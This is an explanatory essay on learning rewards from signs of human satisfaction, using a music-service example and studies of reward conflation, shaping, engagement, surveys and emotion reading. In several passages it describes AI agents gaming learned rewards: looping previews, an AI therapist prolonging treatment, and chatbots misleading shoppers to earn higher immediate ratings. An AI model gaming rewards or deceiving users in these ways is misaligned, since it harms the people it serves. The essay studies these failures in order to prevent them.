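Evolution may have equipped people with rewards for the causes of a good life. If so, perhaps an AI should learn those rewards and promote whatever triggers them. Butlin (2021) examines this idea in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. A person's reward function, in Butlin's sense, is her innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when she learns what to value. Rewards include food, sex and some social interactions, but not ice cream, books or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value. Butlin judges the idea by whether a life that scored highly by this function would be good for the person living it.

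A life high in reward may also be a good life. If high social reward requires real friends and family, such a life would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and achievement, since people explore and learn without any outside incentive. Some researchers explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. The agent that played with empty boxes shows how such a reward could arise.

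Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. Reward signals arise inside a person, so stimulating her brain directly might give her a high-reward life. If pleasure is reward, life in Nozick's experience machine could also be high in reward. People may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or no reward function.

The optimistic case depends heavily on the assumption that social reward requires real friends. If an AI could trigger the same signals with a convincing imitation of a friend, it would have no reason to help anyone find real ones.

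Even a well-functioning human reward system need not measure satisfaction. Psychologists report that people choose as though outcomes will feel better than they do. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that this gap may be an evolutionary solution to a design problem. If so, a music service that copied the signals guiding people's choices would overestimate how much they enjoy the results.

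### Mistaking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins its case against rewarding the causes of satisfaction with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant might conclude that she likes the taste and cook vegetables more often. But if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

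The assistant has to distinguish the reward r of a state, meaning how good it is in itself, from its value V, which includes what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The larger β is, the more the learned reward pays for means as though they were ends.

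Their example has three states, which a music service can illustrate. Most of the time, the listener hears background music, worth 0. At each step, if the agent tries to move on, she is ready for an opera with a small probability ε. She must first hear a boring spoken introduction, worth −1. The agent can then play the opera, worth M, or another introduction. After the opera, she returns to background music.

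The best policy always moves on. Each round then contains an average of 1/ε steps of background music, one introduction and one opera, so the average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 99/102, or about 0.97. The worst policy plays introductions forever and averages −1 per step.

If background music has a value of 0, the opera has a value of about 99. The introduction is boring, but it has a value of about 97 because the opera can follow immediately. If β is just 3%, the learned reward is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9, for the introduction and still about 100 for the opera. Under these learned rewards, the best policy for the listener averages (1.9 + 100)/102, or about 1.0 per step, while playing introductions forever averages 1.9. The agent therefore plays introductions forever, which is the worst possible result for the listener.

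The agent would still play the opera with β at 1%. It would switch away at about 2%, or roughly ε + 1/M, so the better and rarer the opera is, the less conflation is needed to make the agent switch. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation leads to the worst policy in this example once M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also show how reward learning can produce conflation. Suppose people compare two one-step clips that start in the same state, and judge each clip by both what happens in it and what they expect afterwards. Since the starting state is the same, their choice depends only on the values of the two end states. A standard reward model assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clips, so it treats these values as rewards. With unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, which means β is 1. For example, a listener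 might prefer a clip that ends with the introduction because she is looking forward to the opera, and the service would assign a high reward to the introduction itself. Longer clips would give a mixture of reward and value.

Something similar has happened in practice. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues used a reward learned from people to train an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Handwritten rewards can fail in the same way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles.

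Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. If the AI is rewarded for these early successes, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI can collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing her.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than their formula. They suggest that the danger arises when an agent can't often reach the best states but can easily repeat states that are valuable only as steps towards them. A music service may well fit this description, because a listener only occasionally discovers a piece that moves her deeply, while an agent can play her previews all day.

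The best reward function in the boxes experiment also rewarded a means to an end, but Singh and colleagues had tested it by counting meals. A designer who learns a reward from listeners' choices has no comparable way to find out that the agent is producing introductions but not satisfaction.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can reward progress without changing which policies are best. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

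F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount. The agent earns a bonus for entering a promising state, and pays it back when it leaves.

A simplified version of the opera example shows the difference this makes. Let A be background music, B the introduction, and C the opera, which ends the session and gives a reward of 10. The introduction now carries no penalty. The agent starts in A, and from B it can go on to C or back to A. Let γ = 0.9.

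| Policy | No bonus | Bonus of 3 for every introduction | Shaping, with Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to C | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Back and forth between A and B forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent does better by never reaching the opera. With shaping, entering B earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and leaving it subtracts 3. That loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and a round trip earns nothing overall. Going on to the opera earns 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as without any bonus.

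This works because the potentials of the states in between cancel. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. If the last state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent can't change its starting state. Even a badly wrong potential therefore doesn't change which policy scores best. With Φ(B) = −3, the two policies still score 9 and 0, though the agent might take longer to discover the opera.

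The guarantee holds only if the shaping term uses the same discount as the agent. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that in tasks that end, every final state must have a potential of 0. Suppose the agent could also end the session immediately by annoying the listener until she left, and the designer mistakenly gave that ending a potential of 20. The agent would earn 0.9 × 20 = 18, twice as much as it would from the opera. The designer may change the potential during training, but only in particular ways. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that the guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary bonuses that change over time, and that repeated bonuses at each step can reward the agent for delaying the end of a task.

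Shaping makes even the value function, V, safe to use. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) proposes V as a potential, though only as an ideal, since nobody knows the true V. Without discounting, the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example would gain 97 from shaping on reaching the introduction and another 2 on reaching the opera, then lose 99 on returning to background music. If it stayed with introductions, it would gain nothing more from shaping and would keep receiving −1 per step. Using all of V as a potential therefore does no harm in this example, although adding just a 3% share of V directly to the reward ruins the policy.

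The practical benefit of shaping varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it can make learning 5 to 50 times faster when rewards are rare. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed, but performance was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, uses the idea loosely. It borrows the form of the shaping term but applies it to whole groups of attempts, so it does not claim the full guarantee.

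Singh and colleagues raise the more basic objection that leaving the best policy unchanged is of little use to an agent that can't find it. When the bird was rewarded only for eating, its faulty model led it to plans that got it stuck. It needed a bonus that changed its behaviour permanently, which shaping can't provide because its influence fades as the agent learns.

Shaping also needs a reward for the goal itself. If that reward is for finished songs, shaping leaves the reward's faults in place. If the designer gives no such reward because she can't observe enjoyment, every policy that starts in the same state gets the same total reward, −Φ(s_0), so the agent has nothing to optimise. Potential-based shaping can therefore guide an agent towards a goal the designer has already specified, but it can't make the causes of satisfaction a substitute for satisfaction.

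### Whose description of the cause

Anyone who rewards a cause has to describe it, and the listener may describe it differently from the service. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that what people value depends on latent variables in their models of the world. People care about trees, friends and strangers' happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about how these things really are, not just about their own estimates. But some things people care about may not exist, and Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

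The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the real world corresponds to the variables a person cares about in her own model. If the AI adopts her model, it may make bad predictions, because the model may be wrong. If it uses a better model, the things she cares about may not appear in it.

Suppose a music service has a listener who loves the songs of a lost island people, but a record label invented both the people and their songs. She thinks she is asking for more of that people's music, which doesn't exist. The service can instead offer her more songs from the label, similar songs by other musicians, or traditional songs from real islands.

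If the designer's goal is felt satisfaction, the problem is smaller, because the service can reward whatever features of the music predict her enjoyment, whether or not she would recognise them. But one cause of her enjoyment may be her belief that the island people existed, so an agent rewarded for every cause would have a reason to keep the truth from her. Such deception achieves nothing if the goal is instead for her to get what she wanted.

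Even when the thing that satisfies someone exists, the AI may learn to reward the wrong description of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks worlds with mass graves low, but the graves appear mostly in pictures of news reports, so the AI learns to treat mass killings as acceptable if they stay out of the news. Similarly, a listener who wants human performers may approve playlists labeled "human performers". If the service rewards the label, the agent's reward doesn't depend on who is singing.

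Wentworth thinks only some concepts cause this trouble. "Tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the world, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. Volume and tempo are similar, so the service can reward them with little risk of misunderstanding. "Human performer" is harder, because the listener may never have considered a track on which software replaced half the singer's notes. A modern language model might guess correctly what she would say about it, but the designer would still have to make the reward depend on that guess and not on the label.

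### When rewarding causes is safe

Rewarding causes is fairly safe when the agent can't collect the reward repeatedly without producing the satisfaction. An agent that picks the next song for an attentive listener from a fixed catalogue is roughly in this situation. It can earn a reward for songs that suit her only by playing her one, and little can go wrong between her hearing the song and enjoying it. A reward for comfortable volume is also low-risk if it stops rising once the volume is comfortable.

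An agent that plans whole evenings has more opportunities to substitute means for ends. Giving a bonus only once, such as for the first introduction, prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but may still distort its choices. If the designer has an acceptable reward for the end, potential-based shaping is better. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a method for controlling language-model agents, rewards only the quality of the finished task. It gives no bonuses for particular patterns of action because they can change which policy is best.

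For an agent that can't learn from such a reward, a bonus like the one Singh and colleagues found may be worth the risk. The designer then needs some way to measure the end itself, and should retest the bonus against it whenever the agent improves or the setting changes. A bonus that corrected an earlier version of the agent may mislead the current one, and strong optimisation can break even a link between cause and enjoyment that held in earlier tests.

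When the designer can't measure satisfaction well, as with a listener who can't report her feelings, limiting what the agent can do protects people better than refining its reward. For example, the agent could choose only among songs her family knows she has loved, at a volume her carer has set. It might still play the wrong song, but the carer could turn it off.

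## What choices, clicks and reports reveal about satisfaction

A designer needs evidence about which listeners are satisfied, whether she rewards causes, limits the agent or tests a bonus. She has only signs to go on, such as what listeners choose, how they use the service, what they tell it and how they look while they listen.

How much an action reveals about satisfaction depends on how much more often satisfied listeners take it than unsatisfied ones. Suppose listeners let 90% of the songs they enjoy play to the end, and also 60% of the songs they don't enjoy, often because they are in another room. If the designer starts with even odds that a listener is enjoying a song, a finished play raises the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A skip lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, so a skip is better evidence than a finished play. If listeners replay 10% of the songs they enjoy and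 1% of the others, a replay raises the probability to 91%, but listeners never replay the other 90% of the songs they enjoy.

These rates change with circumstances. Drivers skip less than other listeners, even when they dislike what is playing, because reaching for the phone is dangerous. The designer therefore needs to know why a sign correlates with satisfaction to tell when it will stop.

### Choices

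Many economists treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. On that view, if a well-informed listener prefers one album to another, she is by definition better off with the one she prefers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson rejected this view in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), because people sometimes prefer things for someone else's sake, and false beliefs sometimes lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson still thought economists could use preferences as reliable evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them.

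A listener who puts on a familiar song while she cooks alone is choosing for herself and is a good judge of what is good for her. She isn't choosing for herself if the music is for her daughter's party, and she isn't a good judge if she picks an unknown album by its cover. Partial knowledge of what is good for her is often enough to tell whether she is a good judge, though a critic could object that we would need to know what is good for her first. For example, if she buys a record because she wrongly thinks it was recorded live, we can see that her choice is weak evidence without a theory of welfare.

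In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested how closely choices follow expected happiness. They gave 2,699 people pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. Most people answered both questions, but the researchers asked some only one, to check whether the first answer influenced the second. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6.

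Among people who said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier, the two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. Predicted happiness was also the best single predictor of choice. But in all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. In a Denver doctor's waiting room, for example, 70% of respondents thought a job with more sleep would make them happier than a higher-paid one, but only 59% would choose it. Twelve percent expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher-paid job, and only 1% did the opposite.

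Among Cornell University students who expected a difference in happiness, 62% thought they would be happier following their interests than pursuing a more practical career, but only 30% would choose to follow their interests. A designer who saw only the choices would wrongly conclude that most of these students expected to be happier in the practical career. Surveying more students wouldn't correct the error, because it is systematic.

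People who choose the less happy option may not be making a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped explain choices. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index*, a later account of the research, raises the possibility that scientists who treat such choices as errors have misunderstood what people want. If so, the choices may reflect desire satisfaction. The Denver sample fits this reading, because choices there matched predictions of being "more satisfied with life" better than predictions of feeling happier during a typical week.

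Predictions can also be wrong. *Ecological Engineering*, an article on how people can reshape their surroundings to achieve their goals, describes people as poor forecasters of their own happiness because they underestimate how much they will get used to a change. They seem to expect a higher income to make them happier than it does. The students who expected to be happier following their interests may have been wrong too. The survey therefore compares two signs of satisfaction without measuring satisfaction itself.

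Choosing the next song is less like choosing a career than like choosing between a free apple and a free orange, another of the survey's scenarios. Little besides enjoyment is at stake in the fruit choice, and only 5% of the students who expected one fruit to make them happier chose the other. When someone picks a song they know, the choice is probably good evidence that they will enjoy it. Deciding to spend the year working through all of Wagner's operas may owe much more to purpose and status.

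### Clicks and other engagement

People make most of their choices online with little thought. They linger on a post or let a video run, and the platform treats this as a preference. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared such preferences with what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of them. The algorithm ranked posts by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or engage in other ways. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. The users saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one.

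Twitter users rated the algorithm's posts only slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political posts lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent and stated preference conflicted for political posts. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents. Both sets of posts depended on whom the users followed, so their choice of accounts doesn't explain the difference.

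Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by the user's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. Most of the change came from removing posts by political opponents and posts attacking the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed, so the result may not carry over to a real platform.

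Wanting to see a post is also different from enjoying it. Someone may follow news of a war even though it makes her miserable. The study shows that engagement and stated preference differ, but it can't show which is closer to felt satisfaction. On average, the posts the algorithm selected made readers feel slightly happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of satisfaction than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 Americans about their basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The posts available from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts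 correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but the average correlation for replies was near zero (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They haven't tested this causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, so the finding about replies is based on little data.

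A music service that used comments as its reward signal could make the same mistake. Listeners might write hundreds of furious comments under a bad cover of a song they love and none under a recording that moved them deeply.

### Memory and the moment

The designer could instead ask listeners how satisfied they were. If she asks at the end of the evening, their answers depend on what they remember, which is not a simple total of what they felt.

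In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues tested 32 students with cold water. In one trial, each student held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds. The experimenters warmed the water by about a degree during those 30 seconds, but it was still unpleasantly cold. When the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 (69%) chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

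Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose the cold hurts at a level of 8 for the first 60 seconds and 6 for the next 30. Adding up the pain in each second gives 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. Averaging the worst moment and the last gives 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the long one seems less painful in memory.

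Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman found a similar effect in a 2003 trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. The doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time after the examination for a random half of the patients, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the examination itself. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others.

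If listeners remember music in the same way, a dull evening that ends with a favourite song could get a higher rating than a consistently pleasant one. The designer could avoid relying on memory by asking a few listeners at random moments how the music feels. Each listener would answer only occasionally, and their average answer would estimate how good the listening was from moment to moment. But the question would interrupt the experience it was meant to measure, which matters more during the slow movement of a quartet than during a workout playlist.

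Lewis thought that a symphony was worth more than the sum of its movements. On that view, a listener who remembers the evening with the great ending as the better one may be judging it correctly as a whole, since a good ending can change the significance of everything before it. This defense of the remembered verdict is much less plausible for cold water, because 30 extra seconds of discomfort hardly change the significance of the first 60. The students' preference looks more like the kind of mistake Lewis thought people could make when they compare past experiences.

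### Waiting for the consequences

Sometimes a later answer is better because the person has learned something. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that give shopping advice. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution may be happy with a chatbot that wrongly tells her a model has it, until she unpacks the television and discovers the error. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the purchase and its outcome before anyone judges the conversation.

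Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a customer's needs, but a misleading chatbot makes her think the chance is 90%. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. Straight after the conversation, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an immediate rating favours the misleading chatbot over an honest one that leads her to buy nothing. In a simulation that uses the correct probability, the purchase has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the honest chatbot scores higher.

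The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it estimates the chance at 40%, the purchase is worth −0.2, and training still favors honesty. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by giving her false hopes about the outcome. But if the simulation wrongly estimated the chance at 60%, the purchase would be worth 0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for talking her into it, whether or not it told the truth.

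A language model played the customer during training. Under standard training on immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose while the customer's actual benefit fell. In a later test, 200 people asked the finished chatbots about products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after finding out whether their purchase met a requirement they had been given.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
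|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable one, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. The immediate ratings were almost identical for the chatbot that misled people and the one that helped them.

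The cold-water experiment seems to favour asking early, and the shopping experiment favours asking late. The better time depends on what the designer wants to find out. A person's memory of how something felt fades with time, while her knowledge of whether she got what she needed often improves. The customer could look at the television and see that she had been wrong, but the student had no similar way to check how the cold water had felt.

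This limits what simulated hindsight could do for a music service. A shop can check a television's specifications to see whether it has 8K resolution, but there is no such record of which albums a listener will grow to love, so a simulation of her reactions would have to assume what the designer is trying to find out. Hindsight would help more with the listener who wants only human performers. If the service told her that a machine had made her favourite track, her next rating would be better evidence of whether she had got what she wanted, but worse evidence of how much she had enjoyed the track when she thought a person was singing.

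### Answers on a scale

Even an honest, well-timed answer is usually a choice from a short list, such as "not too satisfied", "fairly satisfied" and "very satisfied". To compare two playlists, a designer will probably turn the answers into numbers and average them. In the example below, ten listeners rate each playlist.

| | Not too satisfied | Fairly satisfied | Very satisfied | Average with scores of 0, 1 and 2 | Average with scores of 0, 1 and 4 |
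|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist A | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Playlist B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Both sets of scores keep the answers in order, but they rank the playlists differently. B scores higher than A when the step from "fairly" to "very" is worth more than twice the step from "not too" to "fairly". The answers don't show how large these steps are.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that a group can score higher under any scores that respect the order of the answers and still be less happy on average. Suppose another playlist gets no "not too satisfied" answers, seven "fairly" and three "very". It beats A under any such scores. But people who give the same answer can feel very differently. A's two "very satisfied" listeners might be ecstatic, while the other playlist's three are barely satisfied enough to choose that answer. The answers alone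 would settle which group is happier on average only under conditions so strict that Bond and Lang doubt any real data will ever meet them.

Researchers often assume that satisfaction follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first group seems happier. If we replace every listener's level x by e^x and move the boundaries between the answers in the same way, the listeners keep their order and give the same answers as before. But the mean of each group becomes e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are its old mean and standard deviation. That is about 3.1 for the first group and 3.7 for the second, so the second group now seems happier. Bond and Lang prove that a transformation of this general kind can reverse the ranking unless the two groups have exactly the same variance.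 They reversed standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, reply that a reversal requires people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that people appear to use it roughly linearly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure non-linearity by how unequal the steps between answers are, from 0 for equal steps to 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. The ranking of playlists A and B changes when this measure reaches one third. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments, many people used scales linearly or nearly so, and extreme departures were rare.

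They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. A plausible amount of non-linearity could reverse about 25% of the wellbeing results in leading economics journals. If the answers could be given any increasing set of scores, about 60% could be reversed. So Bond and Lang are right about what the answers alone can show, but evidence about how people use scales supports many of the comparisons. Medians avoid the problem of unequal steps because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. Response times may also help, because people tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers.

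The reply is less reassuring for someone building a reward signal. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the direction of an effect was usually robust but the relative size of two effects was not, and the choices of an agent that maximises average reward depend on relative sizes. Suppose the agent can play an album that always leaves the listener fairly satisfied, or one that leaves her very satisfied half the time and not too satisfied the other half. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, both albums earn the same average reward. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, the risky album earns twice as much. The designer's choice of scores therefore determines how much risk the agent takes with the listener's satisfaction.

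All of this assumes that listeners use the scale in the same way. If one person answers "very satisfied" where another, equally satisfied, answers "fairly satisfied", a service that averages their answers will favour whatever suits the more generous raters.

### A reward built from surveys

Large platforms use survey answers in their rewards, although few users give any, as at Kuaishou. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a 2025 conference paper by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, describes a large commercial recommender where about 2% of people who saw a survey answered it. Roughly one in thousands of recorded interactions came with an answer.

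In more than two million interactions that had a survey response, people who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But ratings could differ widely between interactions with similar completion, so the survey answers contained information that behaviour did not.

To fill in the missing answers, the team trained a neural network to predict whether a user would have rated an item 4 or 5 out of 5. Most actual answers were favourable, perhaps because people tend to respond about things they liked, so a model could score well by predicting that everyone was satisfied. Giving unfavourable answers three to five times the weight in training produced the best predictions. The extra weight helps the model learn from the complaints in the data, but it can't recover the opinions of people who were too annoyed to answer.

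The agent's reward was engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction. If a user would spend 20 minutes on one item, with a 70% predicted chance of being satisfied, and 10 minutes on another, with a 90% chance, the rewards are 14 and 9, so the longer item still gets the higher reward. In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version that worked best set the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance was below 75%, so the longer item would get 0 and the shorter one 9. Despite the paper's title, this differs from potential-based shaping because it deliberately changes which recommendations are best.

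The team compared this agent with one rewarded only for engagement, in a live experiment lasting over a month. Five-star survey answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and dismissals of recommended items fell by 3.03%, although none of these actions was part of the satisfaction model. The changes are small, but several different measures improved, which would be surprising if the agent had merely learned to score well on its own satisfaction model.

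The paper's main measure, satisfied engagement, rose by 0.23%. This is weaker evidence because the measure depends on a second model that also predicts survey answers. Christakopoulou and colleagues call that model's scores "ground truth", but if both models are inaccurate for the same users, such as those who never answer surveys, their scores can match and still be wrong.

The model predicted survey answers about as well from the user's history and circumstances alone as from the item and the time spent on it alone. This finding deserves some caution, because the history may show what the user likes, but may also show that she gives everything five stars. If her generosity raises every prediction equally, it doesn't affect how an agent ranks items for her. But with a cut-off at 75%, it could put all her items above the cut-off and leave most of a stricter user's items below it.

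### Faces, voices and conversations

A service with a camera or microphone could estimate listeners' emotions instead of asking about them. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) proposes this as a reward for social robots. Programs estimate a person's emotions from their face and voice, and a formula adds up the estimates using weights that the designer chooses. The robot gets a reward at every moment without interrupting anyone, and Kingsford presents the result as an objective measure of how well different robots perform.

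Kingsford tested the function on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube, including interviews, debates and people crying. Its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with human labels and so accounted for about a quarter of the variation in them. Each label was an onlooker's rating of how desirable it would be for a robot to have caused the scene. The test therefore compared a program's reading of the people in the clips with an onlooker's, without asking the people themselves. The face program identified the right emotion 69% of the time on its own test images. The voice programs were right only about a third of the time, and were trained on recordings of actors, who may not have felt what they were expressing.

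Expressions are indirect evidence of satisfaction, as clicks are, even though a laugh seems to be part of being amused and a click comes afterwards. People also laugh out of politeness, and someone with facial paralysis can still be amused. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that expressions vary too much between situations, people and cultures for anyone to infer an emotion reliably from a face alone. Kingsford likewise describes emotions as internal states that nobody can observe directly. The designer therefore has to find out how often an expression goes with satisfaction.

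Even if a system could read emotions perfectly, its designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. If the formula gives sadness a negative weight, a listener who weeps at Lewis's lament will lower the song's reward, even if it is the best thing she has heard all year. Kingsford's function also tended to mistake strong but neutral arousal for fear or anger, so it could misread people listening to heavy metal.

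Facial expressions are most useful where other signs are missing, as they often are for listeners with dementia. A carer who knows such a listener may recognise the face she makes when she is upset. A program that learned from that carer's judgments would have better grounds for interpreting the listener's expressions than one that learned from actors, but it would also learn the carer's mistakes.

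In conversation, a system can ask about a person's reaction as well as observe it. When a listener talks to a music assistant, her next words are often a reaction to its last choice, and interaction-grounded learning tries to infer a hidden reward from such reactions. Like a skip, these reactions can mislead. If she repeats her request, she may dislike the song, or the assistant may have misheard the title. If she goes quiet, she may be absorbed in the music or have given up. The assistant can ask whether it played the right song, and her answer may distinguish between explanations that observation alone can't. Too many questions would annoy her, so the assistant should ask only when her answer could change what it plays next.

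## When can hidden satisfaction be inferred, and what to do when it cannot?

Suppose listeners replay song A 74% of the time and song B 26% of the time, and the designer wants to know what share of listeners each song satisfies. One interpretation, the fan reading, assumes that satisfied listeners replay a song 90% of the time and dissatisfied listeners 10% of the time. Under that assumption, A satisfies 80% of its listeners, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and B satisfies 20% by the same calculation.

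The two rates could also be swapped, so that dissatisfied listeners replay 90% of the time and satisfied ones 10%. This could happen if people replay songs they couldn't get into, to give them another try. On this second-chance reading, A satisfies 20% of its listeners and B satisfies 80%. Both readings predict the same replays, so more plays wouldn't help the designer choose between them. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it, and satisfaction is not identifiable from these replays.

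The designer can tell the two readings apart if she also knows that a random song usually disappoints. Suppose 10% of the catalogue is like A and 90% is like B. A song picked at random then satisfies 26% of listeners on the fan reading and 74% on the second-chance reading, so only the fan reading fits what she knows. She has to learn how often a random song disappoints from something other than the replays. It is safe to assume that most songs disappoint in a catalogue of millions, but not in a playlist made by the listener's best friend.

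### Feedback with no agreed meaning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea into a general method, intended for devices such as a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's signals, or a smart speaker that learns how one person expresses pleasure and annoyance. In each round, the learner observes a context x, such as the listener and the time of day. It takes an action a, such as playing a song, and receives feedback y, which can be anything it can record. The learner tries to maximise a latent reward r, which is either 1 or 0 and which it never observes.

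The learner looks for a policy π and a decoder ψ at the same time. The decoder gives each possible piece of feedback a score between 0 and 1, as an estimate of the latent reward. If the learner simply maximised the average score, it would choose a decoder that scores everything as 1. Xie and colleagues therefore compare each policy with one that is known to be bad, usually choosing at random, and maximise the difference:

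V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

Here V(π, ψ) is the average score under policy π. Xie and colleagues assume that the feedback depends on the context and the action only through the latent reward. Given that a listener is satisfied, her reaction must not depend on who she is or what she heard. The difference then equals

[V(π) − V(π_bad)] × Δψ

where V(π) is the true average reward, and Δψ is the average score after a reward of 1 minus the average score after a reward of 0. The learner can estimate the product from its data, although it can't observe either factor.

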